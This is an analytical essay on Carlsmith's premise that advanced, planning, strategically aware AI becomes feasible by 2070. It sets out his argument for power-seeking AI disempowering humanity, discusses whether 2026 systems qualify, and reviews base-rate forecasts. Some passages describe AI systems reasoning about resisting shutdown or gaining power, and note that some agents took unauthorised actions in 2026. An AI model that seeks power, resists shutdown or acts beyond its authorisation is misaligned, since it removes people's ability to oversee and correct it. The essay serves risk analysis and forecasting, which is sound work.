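# Forecasting when advanced, planning, strategically aware AI becomes feasible to build, and how likely it is by 2070

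## The question and the argument it comes from

The feasibility premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, called these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) and gave the premise a probability of 65%. People have tried to estimate when systems like these might arrive by studying the history of other technologies, calculating how much computing power the systems might need, surveying AI researchers, asking forecasters with good track records, and extending the trends in what existing systems can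 do.

Much of the interest in the number comes from its role as the first of six steps in an argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. By this Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

### Six premises and their credences

Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked on existential risk, and made it public in April 2021. It belonged to a project there called "Worldview Investigations", though in the post that released it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described the views as his own, rough and unstable, and not those of the institution. The argument runs as follows, with everything to happen by 2070:

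1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, say more than a trillion dollars of damage between them (65%).
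5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity (40%).
6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios of AI power-seeking that do not quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but he did not change the six original figures, so it is unclear from the note whether he had grown more confident about feasibility or more worried about a later step. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which he wrote in 2023 for Oxford University Press' *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), he thought it "more likely than not" that building and deploying powerful AI agents would become feasible within his lifetime. This only partly answers the question,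 because "more likely than not" could mean 65% or a much higher probability.

The percentages are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in claims, stated as probabilities. Someone with a credence of 65% thinks the claim is a little less than twice as likely to be true as false. Credences are not measured frequencies, and two people can look at the same evidence, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still hold different ones.

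Five of the six are also conditional: each gives the probability of one claim on the supposition that others are true. The 80% on incentives is Carlsmith's credence that strong incentives will exist *if* APS systems are feasible. To get his credence that both things will happen by 2070, one multiplies 0.65 by 0.80, which gives 0.52. The condition can change the number a good deal. In an appendix Carlsmith boils the argument down to three premises and leaves out the one about incentives, and there his credence in the third premise drops from 40% to 35%. The claim itself is the same. What has gone is the supposition that people badly want these systems, and without it he thinks a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. (The two figures together imply a credence of about 15% for the case where strong incentives are absent, since 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35.)

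Other writers, including the philosopher David Thorstad in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, have restated the premises without the conditions, which makes it easier to attack one premise at a time. But a reader who assigns probabilities to the premises in that form can't simply multiply them, because each probability in the product should be conditional on the earlier premises being true.

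The feasibility premise is the exception. It comes first and doesn't depend on any other, so one can study it without first settling anything about incentives or alignment. Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument three times, with fewer premises or in terms of the chance that things go well, and each version keeps a 65% chance that APS systems become feasible and a 35% chance that they don't. The argument would also be hard to make without this premise. In the comments under his post, Carlsmith called it "fairly weak", in the logical sense that it assumes little. In most scenarios where AI systems disempower humanity by 2070, APS systems become feasible first, although he allows that a system short of that standard might also seek power.

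### Why 2070

Carlsmith chose 2070 to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He does not predict that anything will happen in 2070 itself.

The argument itself does not depend on a date. If APS systems first become feasible in 2085, the first premise is false, but the reasons for thinking that such systems would seek power are as strong or as weak as before. Carlsmith does grant that timing matters in one respect, because it affects how much we can learn about the risky systems from present systems and conditions. His percentages also apply only to 2070, and he says they would be higher with a later deadline, or if we assumed that sufficiently advanced systems exist. A low credence in the feasibility premise is therefore only limited reassurance, since someone can consistently put 20% on feasibility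 by 2070 and 90% on feasibility by 2150.

### Possible, affordable, built, deployed

Discussions of AI timelines often fail to distinguish four events: building an APS system becomes possible, meaning that people would know how to do it or could find out by trying; building one becomes affordable; somebody builds one; and somebody deploys one. The feasibility premise covers only the first two.

The feasibility premise could be true in 2070 even if no one had built an APS system. Carlsmith gives the example of human cloning, which he understands people avoid mainly for ethical rather than technical reasons, and governments could treat APS systems the same way. The premise also requires that building one be affordable. If everyone agreed on how to train an APS system but the training would cost more than any state or company could raise, the premise would be false. Carlsmith names no sum where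 he sets out the premise, and he doesn't say whose budget counts. A project that only the richest government could pay for presumably qualifies, but that is a guess about his meaning.

Nobody can deploy a system until someone has built it, and nobody can build one unless it is possible and someone can pay for it. Deployment by a given date is therefore no more probable than building by that date, which is no more probable than feasibility. This helps when a forecast is about deployment or building rather than feasibility, or the reverse. Someone's probability that building APS systems will be feasible by 2070 should be at least as high as their probability that such systems will be at work in the economy by then. Their probabilities for building and deployment should be no higher than their probability for feasibility. Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility is consistent with a much lower probability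 of deployment.

The surest proof that an APS system is feasible would be to build one. If nobody has done this by 2070, the forecast will be hard to score, because observers will still have to argue about whether anyone could have built one.

Restatements of the argument often change the event being forecast. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, lists as a precondition that the relevant systems "will be developed in the not-too-distant future", which is a claim about whether they will be built, not whether building them will be feasible, and gives no year. She also separates timing from how capable, goal-directed and self-aware the systems will be, whereas Carlsmith includes comparable properties in the definition of an APS system. Thorstad keeps Carlsmith's wording but labels the premise "Possibility", which omits financial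 feasibility. Carlsmith's own 2023 version refers to its becoming feasible to "create and deploy" powerful agents, a slightly stronger condition than the 2021 premise. These differences are small, but two people whose forecasts differ by twenty percentage points may be forecasting different things.

### Why a single year is not enough

A forecaster's view of when something will happen is best pictured as a cumulative probability curve. For each year, the curve gives the probability that the event will have happened by the end of that year. The curve can't fall, because anything that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2060. It doesn't have to reach 100%, because the forecaster may think the event might never happen. The median year is when the curve crosses 50%, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then.

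News reports and surveys often give the median year alone. Here are two invented forecasters who share one:

| By the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 30% |
| 2040 | 20% | 42% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 80% | 56% |
| 2070 | 95% | 60% |

A and B would both say they expect APS systems in 2050. But A is nearly certain of the feasibility premise, perhaps because A believes that progress is steady and that the amount of work left is roughly known. B is a little less confident of the premise than Carlsmith was, and might believe that present methods will either produce APS systems soon or run into an obstacle that could take a century to overcome.

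A and B would also draw different conclusions if 2050 passed and APS systems were still out of reach. Each would have 50 percentage points of probability left. A put 45 of those points on the next twenty years, so A's probability of arrival by 2070 would now be 90%. B put only 10 there, so B's would be 20%. A would see the miss as a short delay, while B would see it as strong evidence that the obstacle is real.

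Conversely, a reader can infer from Carlsmith's 65% probability by 2070 that his median year fell before 2070, but not whether it fell in 2035 or 2065.

### What the 65% rested on

Carlsmith's report contains very little evidence for his 65% estimate. He says that forecasts of this kind are difficult and "fuzzily defined", that he won't spend much time on them, and that he is mainly interested in the second to fifth premises. Near the end, he explains that the 65% comes mainly from his own forecast of the trajectory of AI progress, which he does not discuss in the report. It draws on expert opinion, his own opinion, and investigations by Ajeya Cotra, David Roodman and Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy. He then adds three "quick data points".

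The first is Cotra's model, which bases its estimate of the computation advanced AI would need on the human brain. It gave a probability of more than 65% that transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, would be developed by 2070. It is the only one of the three that gives a figure for 2070.

The second comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. In mid-April 2021 its forecasters put 54% on machines reaching parity with human intelligence by 2040, and their median year for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2038. Anything achieved by those years has also been achieved by 2070, so the forecasts imply probabilities of at least 54% and 50% by 2070 for their respective milestones. However, the 2038 date belonged to a question about "weakly general" AI, according to *Summary*, a digest of Carlsmith's argument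 posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the post *AI probability trees* judges APS systems to be much more advanced than the AGI that Metaculus describes. An easier milestone arrives sooner, so the 2038 date makes the feasibility premise look safer than it is. The forecast was also unstable, moving from 2038 to 2027 by September 2023, according to *Summary*.

The third data point is a 2017 survey of AI experts, and it probably errs in the opposite direction. The experts gave a median probability of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on how the surveyors put the question, that by 2066 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An APS system has to beat the best people at some tasks that bring power, but Carlsmith says it need not reach human level at everything, so someone who accepts the survey's figures should usually give higher ones for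 APS systems. The same experts gave only a 3% or 10% probability to the full automation of labour by 2066. Some of that gap may arise because employers don't immediately use machines for everything they can do. But Carlsmith calls the experts' views "notably inconsistent" and advises against giving the specific numbers much weight.

The three points fall loosely around the 65%, but nobody could derive that figure from them, and none of them is about APS systems. They are also not fully independent of Carlsmith, because Cotra's model and the two other investigations he names all came out of his own organisation. He acknowledges a similar problem with the people he talks to most about AI risk, who are friends and colleagues "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about it. He expects this to have influenced his judgement in ways that are difficult to correct.

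Carlsmith defends a lower limit more firmly than his estimate of 65%. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but a probability below about 10% seems to him "weirdly confident", and he denies that the difficulty of forecasting justifies assuming a very low probability. This seems right. A person at 5% is offering odds of 19 to 1 that about half a century of further research will not make APS systems feasible, and ignorance about the future is a poor basis for such odds. But it is also a poor basis for a forecast of 95%, and the argument gives no reason to prefer 65% to 30% or 80%, nor does Carlsmith claim that it does. He encourages readers with different forecasts to substitute their own numbers or choose a different milestone of AI progress.

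## What counts as such a system, and whether those of 2026 qualify

An APS system must meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions. These are loose enough that informed people can disagree about whether the best AI systems of late 2026 show that the feasibility premise has already come true.

### Advanced capabilities

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at "some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuading or manipulating people, and strategy in business, war and politics. He wants to pick out systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, at least when added together.

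The system should come close to fully automating a task, not just outperform people at part of it. If a chemist works twice as fast with an AI assistant but the assistant can't do the work without her, the assistant doesn't qualify. Many smaller systems working together may count as one system, though. Suppose one program reads papers, another designs experiments and a third runs the laboratory's robots. Together they could have advanced capabilities in research even if none of them could do a researcher's job alone.

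Carlsmith's definition requires neither human-level ability at everything nor superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. It also doesn't require AGI, a term Carlsmith thinks people sometimes use to mean little more than "the big AI thing".

Carlsmith set this bar low on purpose. He wanted a condition that dangerous systems would have to meet, even though some systems that meet it might pose little threat, even in large numbers. He has yet to hear of a good threshold that would also guarantee danger, and doubts that one exists. The low bar makes the feasibility premise easier to satisfy, but it should also lower readers' credence in the later premises, since a weak APS system is less likely to disempower anyone. He asks readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities.

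The condition is also vague, as he admits. He doesn't say how many tasks make a set, or whether "the best humans" are individuals or well-equipped teams. And the tasks that bring power can change. If every bank and government starts using AI to defend its networks, a system that hacks better than any human might gain very little power from hacking.

### Agentic planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The person has some idea of which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses it to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly by their own criteria. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is more like a reflex than agentic planning.

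He puts no constraints on the algorithm. A system qualifies if what it does is close enough to this kind of planning that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. So it doesn't matter whether the system has goals in some deeper sense, as long as the difference would never affect its behaviour.

Several common objections don't apply because they target properties he does not assume. A planner need not maximise expected utility or contain an explicit formula for its objective. Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances, and it need not plan or have objectives except when someone gives it a task. It also need not learn after training or be able to modify itself. A system that can only answer questions may qualify, and so may one built from many parts that don't themselves plan.

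By this standard, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is an agentic planner. MuZero, which learns a model of a game to choose its moves, also qualifies, and Carlsmith understands that various self-driving cars do too. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. He was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft with complex strategies but may not represent their long-term consequences.

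A language model can write an excellent business plan on request without planning anything itself. To count as planning, it would have to choose its outputs because they promote some objective of its own, which could be one a user has just given it. Carlsmith notes that a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, might conceivably do something like this while producing text, and that we may not be able to tell from the text whether it does.

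### Strategic awareness

A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith gives two examples of questions such a system could answer about as well as humans can: what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The system would also use this knowledge when it plans.

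AlphaGo fails this condition because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail it too, though he says he hasn't investigated. A language model that knows a lot about power but doesn't use that knowledge when choosing what to do would also fail.

Strategic awareness differs from situational awareness, a more common term in AI research. Hadshar defines a situationally aware system as one that knows it is an AI system and whether it is in training or deployment. A system could have either property without the other. For example, it might recognise that it is being tested without understanding how controlling a data centre would help it, or it might understand the uses of power but be unable to tell a test from real work.

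### How the definition compares with other milestones

Most published forecasts are about other milestones. The table includes two definitions from Metaculus and one from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Compared with an APS system |
|---|---|---|
| APS system | Beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power and nearly automates them; plans; understands what power would do for its plans | |
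| Transformative AI | AI causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Concerns effects in the world; either could come first |
| HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Much harder: every task, and at lower cost |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Much harder; experts treat it as harder even than HLMI |
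| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a conversation test and does well at language puzzles, school mathematics and an old video game | Much easier |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a two-hour adversarial conversation test, scores highly on expert questions and programming problems, and can assemble a model car | Mostly easier, but requires robotics |
| FRI's AGI | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Much broader, with a lower standard in each field |

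The definitions in the table can't be put in a single order from easy to hard. FRI's professional at the 90th percentile is easier to beat than the best human alive, but a system has to do it in every desk job. Transformative AI is the only one defined by its consequences. Governments might keep APS systems in the laboratory, so that no transformation followed, or many specialised systems that don't plan might transform the economy before APS systems exist.

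A forecast date can shift by decades depending on whether the milestone requires AI to outperform people at some set of tasks, as for APS systems, or at every task, as for HLMI. Suppose machines overtake the best hackers and scientists in 2035 and the best electricians and nurses in 2070. If two forecasters both expected this, the one asked about APS systems could answer 2035, while the one asked about HLMI would answer 2070.

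People's answers also depend on wording, and not always for good reasons. The experts in the 2017 survey that Carlsmith cites thought full automation of labour by 2066 far less likely than HLMI. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Both questions were about what machines could do, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the gap, although some respondents may have had it in mind anyway. Superforecasters have also given different answers for APS systems and for AGI.

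Carlsmith makes this kind of mistake easy, because he invites readers who dislike his vague standard to substitute a more precise one, and his own favourite is more or less HLMI. A reader who adopts it is forecasting a more precisely defined event, but one that is much harder to achieve. Thorstad's restatement of the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) causes a similar problem. Thorstad follows Carlsmith's later wording, in which the systems are merely "relevantly powerful and agentic", and says that critics might doubt whether anyone could build systems "powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070". Someone can reasonably doubt that and still accept the 2021 premise, because an APS system need not be that powerful.

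### Do current systems beat the best humans?

The strongest evidence that the AI systems of 2026 qualify comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which work on Lean and its library of mathematics, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

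Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so it is hard to deny that Claude and Alpöge together outperformed the best humans at this problem. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through the draft. If it holds up, humans were able to solve the problem without AI.

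Whether Claude automated the task is less clear. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises the account on Alpöge's website. He says he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, which used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps, says it "far outpaced me" near the end, and admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts it worked out. By this account, Alpöge picked a promising approach and Claude carried it further than he could have. If his contribution was necessary, Claude did not fully automate the task.

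Nobody has shown that it was necessary. In an earlier attempt, Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but found a different new result. Anthropic says Claude offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and another company mathematician then examined the work. Claude did much of a researcher's job in that attempt without a mathematician choosing the line of attack, though the result was a lesser one.

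OpenAI claims more for its own systems. In September 2026 it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can and credits it to an internal system. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

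In October OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had solved half of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics. The model had proved that the theory "exists", meaning that it has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November, though they don't claim to understand the whole 1,147-page proof. The other half, proving the theory's prediction that there are no massless particles, remains open.

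In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, says he believes that ten Tadeusz Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The AI's proof builds on techniques that Balaban developed in the 1980s. On this view, the AI supplied scarce labour rather than insight beyond people's reach. The distinction may not matter much for Carlsmith's purposes, because someone who could call on ten first-rate mathematicians at will would have an advantage over everyone who couldn't.

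These results need to be read with care, because companies choose what to announce, and we can't tell from a list of solved problems how many attempts failed or how much help the system had. It is also unclear what "the task" is. If it is to produce a valid proof of a stated conjecture, current systems come close to automating it, at least for some conjectures. But mathematical research also includes deciding which questions are worth asking and which approaches are worth a year's work, and there is much less evidence that machines can do this better than the best mathematicians. Research includes explaining proofs to other people too, and Alpöge released only the Lean code, without a version written for human readers. However, a system would not need to explain its discoveries to gain power from them.

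The larger question is whether mathematical ability brings power. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would bring fame and perhaps a million dollars. The result matters here mainly as a sign of what else the same system could do, and Understanding AI gives two incompatible interpretations. Systems that can do this may be close to superintelligence, or their ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, in which case they would struggle to plan a wedding.

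The business professor Ethan Mollick tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on messier work before its public release in November 2026, as he describes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives which parks and water projects local governments are about to fund. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and drew up a marketing plan and prices.

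Few people could do all that from a single instruction, and it is close to the kind of automation Carlsmith has in mind. But Mollick had used the system only briefly, so nobody knows whether the business makes money. He concludes that the model is "almost" AGI, which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but that it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. His definition is also a lower standard than outperforming the best experts.

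Hacking and persuasion would be a more direct test than mathematics, because success at either can bring money, access or followers immediately. Here, too, beating the best humans on a test doesn't show that a system can automate the task. A model might change more minds in an arranged conversation than any champion debater and still be unable to run a political campaign, which requires choosing an audience, keeping its trust for months and responding to an opponent. Similarly, a model that finds software flaws better than any human has done the hardest part of hacking, but whether it has done all of it depends on who chose the target, who supplied the tools and whether anyone was defending the network.

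Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and an optimist about AI, thinks a lack of intelligence is no longer what keeps AI from surpassing people in every field. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that what remains is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Know-how and experimentation are a large part of scientific research in general, so if systems still lack them, they don't yet automate science. In Anthropic's own measurements, Claude leads only a minority of the company's AI research.

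### Planning and awareness in current systems

The planning condition is much easier to meet. AlphaGo met it in 2016, and the agents of 2026 plan over a far wider range of tasks. Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, for which he could find no public instructions. The model read the code of the two applications that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colour of each key and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked the first time. Behaviour like this is difficult to predict without thinking of the system as having a goal and choosing steps towards it, which is enough to count as planning by Carlsmith's standard.

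A more controlled test, ARC-AGI-3, gives the same impression. In it, a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions, works out the goal, models how the environment behaves and plans its actions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other models, but the higher one is more relevant to feasibility because the connecting software is part of what people can build.

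These plans are still fairly short. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that by April the best systems could complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours about 80% of the time. Exercising power often takes months or years. But Carlsmith's planning condition sets no minimum length, so a critic who thinks current agents can't follow a plan for long enough should object that they lack advanced capabilities.

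Strategic awareness is the condition with the least direct evidence either way. Language models learn from a great deal of text about politics, computing and AI itself, so the best of them can very likely answer Carlsmith's two sample questions about as well as an ordinary person. Even older models could discuss the consequences of extreme plans. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

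Thorstad takes the exchange as evidence against extreme misalignment. It is weaker evidence about strategic awareness, because it shows what a model says when asked, while Carlsmith's condition concerns the knowledge a system uses when it acts. Tests of situational awareness don't settle this either, since a model can know that it is an AI system under evaluation without using that fact. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment that gives an agent a long task, varies how much access to more resources or control would help, and finds that the agent's plans change sensibly in response. Some agents took actions in 2026 that nobody had authorised, which fits with strategic awareness but could also come from pursuing an assigned task too single-mindedly.

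### Is the premise already true?

Claims that AGI has arrived don't settle whether the systems of 2026 qualify. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", but the AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

A better case that the premise is already true relies on the wording. Carlsmith requires only "some set of tasks", and mathematics is part of scientific research. AI systems have now solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, in some cases with little reported human direction. The same kind of system plans, and its knowledge of power at least matches most people's. The premise requires only that an APS system be feasible to build, not that one exist. If Wang is right that only know-how and integration are missing, a rich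 company could probably assemble one by connecting existing models to the right tools, data and laboratories. A large collection of such models would count as a single system.

This argument depends on three generous readings of the premise. Solving stated problems in one field has to count as a power-conferring set of tasks. Automation has to count as full even when a human chooses the approach. "Possible to build" has to include systems that need further work of uncertain length. The last reading is risky because, if we allow enough further work, almost any technology that will ever exist is already "possible to build".

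The case against rests on a literal reading of Carlsmith's examples. He lists whole activities, such as scientific research and military strategy, that the system should be able to automate almost fully. Nobody has shown a system that runs a research programme, a company or a campaign from beginning to end better than the best people do, and current systems fail too often at long tasks to be left alone with them. Todd, who thinks that nearly everyone underestimated recent progress, agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. That would be decisive if the question were about transformative AI. It is weaker evidence here because companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology, but a system that could do the work of the best engineers or strategists at a reasonable price would probably have some visible economic effect fairly quickly.

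Other common objections don't show that current systems fall outside the definition of an APS system. The AI researcher Yann LeCun asked how there could be superintelligence when there are no fully self-driving cars and no robots that can match an eight-year-old, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. That is a fair reply to Elon Musk, who had said that superintelligence was here, and it would be a good objection to a claim that HLMI had arrived, but an APS system doesn't need to be able to drive. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that current systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But a system could meet Carlsmith's low bar for APS without having that capability, and the report came out before the autumn's mathematical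 results.

The stricter reading fits Carlsmith's text better, because he asked for nearly full automation of tasks that bring power rather than superhuman performance at some difficult problems. On that reading, the systems of late 2026 meet the planning condition and probably have the knowledge that strategic awareness requires, but no one has shown that they have advanced capabilities. They are much closer to qualifying than the systems of 2021, which Carlsmith thought failed on planning, strategic awareness or both.

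A forecaster who is unsure whether some laboratory could already build an APS system should include that doubt in the estimate for 2070. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that it is feasible now, and a 50% chance that it becomes feasible by 2070 if it isn't, should put 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65% on the premise. This works only if the doubt is about the systems themselves, such as what an unreleased model can do without help. If the doubt is about what "fully automate" means, averaging across meanings gives a number that doesn't correspond to any particular event, so it is better to give a separate forecast for each meaning.

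## Estimates from base rates and economic history

People disagree about how close current AI systems are to qualifying, but forecasters can avoid the dispute by ignoring what those systems can do. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one of the Open Philanthropy investigations that informed Carlsmith's 65% estimate, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computation they use, and whether anyone has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a given date.

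A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering particular evidence. Davidson's is "semi-informative" because it accounts for how hard ambitious research usually is, but not for how AI works or how well AI research is going. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. AGI requires a much broader range of abilities than an APS system does, so his figures should underestimate the probability of the feasibility premise.

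### The updating rule

Davidson starts from a rule of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace's answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if we had seen one extra day with a sunrise and one without. We can apply the same rule to AGI by counting each year since 1956 as a failed attempt to build it. Most people date the start of AI research to the Dartmouth workshop held that year. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance by 2036 is 20%.

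But the same rule gives AI researchers starting in 1956 odds that nobody familiar with research would have accepted: a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If we count months instead of years, the 91% becomes 99%.

So Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, f, and makes the other choices explicit too: when serious attempts began, and what counts as one trial. If f is 1/300, the forecaster reasons as if 300 attempts had already taken place, one of them successful. Each real failure then adds one to the number of attempts. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is:

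1/(n + 1/f)

To get the chance of success at some point in the next m trials, we multiply the chances of failing each one and subtract the result from 1. Take f = 1/300 and yearly trials, with 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of failing in 2021 is 363/364, in 2022 it is 364/365, and so on up to 412/413 in 2070. When we multiply these, almost everything cancels and leaves 363/413. The chance of success by 2070 is therefore 50/413, or about 12%. The general formula is:

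m/(n + m + 1/f − 1)

Assuming that nobody has built AGI in Davidson's sense by the end of 2026, there have been 70 failures, with 44 years left. The chance of AGI by 2070 is then 44/413, or about 11%.

Seventy years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who starts at 1/300 already expects AGI to take centuries (the median is 299 years), so 70 years without it isn't surprising. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not a strong reason to think AGI is a long way off. A very low probability for the next few decades has to come mostly from a belief, held before anyone tried, that the problem would take hundreds or thousands of years.

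The rule also determines how quickly the forecaster learns from failure. Davidson controls this with the number of imaginary successes, which is one in the formulas above. With half a success, failures count double, and at f = 1/300 his figure for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.6%. He rejects much smaller values because they make the forecast change too much after results that weren't very surprising. With a tenth of a success, for example, 50 failed years would cut an annual chance of 1/100 to 1/600.

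### Which past events are relevant

The formula's result depends almost entirely on f. Davidson estimates f from four reference classes, groups of past or possible events that AGI might resemble. The last column below shows the formula's results for his values, with one trial per year from 1956.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2070, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
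| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | At least 1%; 11%; 27% |
| Potentially transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Below 21%, or below 11% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 18% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 16% |

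Davidson thinks the top row is the most relevant. He lists 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields where a century of work produced no success. He tries to correct for this in his cautious estimate by assuming a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years. He thinks the mathematical conjectures are the least relevant, although they have the best data. The row on transformative inventions assumes there have been only two in history.

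He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and says others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. That range gives a probability of 4% to 21% by 2070.

There is no neutral way to choose the reference classes. Davidson's reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality and teleportation. A forecaster who groups AGI with immortality will get a very low probability. A comment on the forum post announcing the work, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, instead uses the people who wonder about AI timing as the reference class. If their number grows exponentially, about half of all those who ever wonder before AI arrives will do so during the last doubling, so we should expect to be close to AI's arrival. But the same argument would have misled people in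 any earlier period of fast-growing interest in AI.

Another comment under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* is that the same prior should work for other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading or highly accurate ten-year forecasts. Davidson uses this to check his method. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each is given a high f, the method will predict an implausible number of revolutions per decade. He bases his upper limit of 1/100 for f on this check, although he has little confidence in the exact figure.

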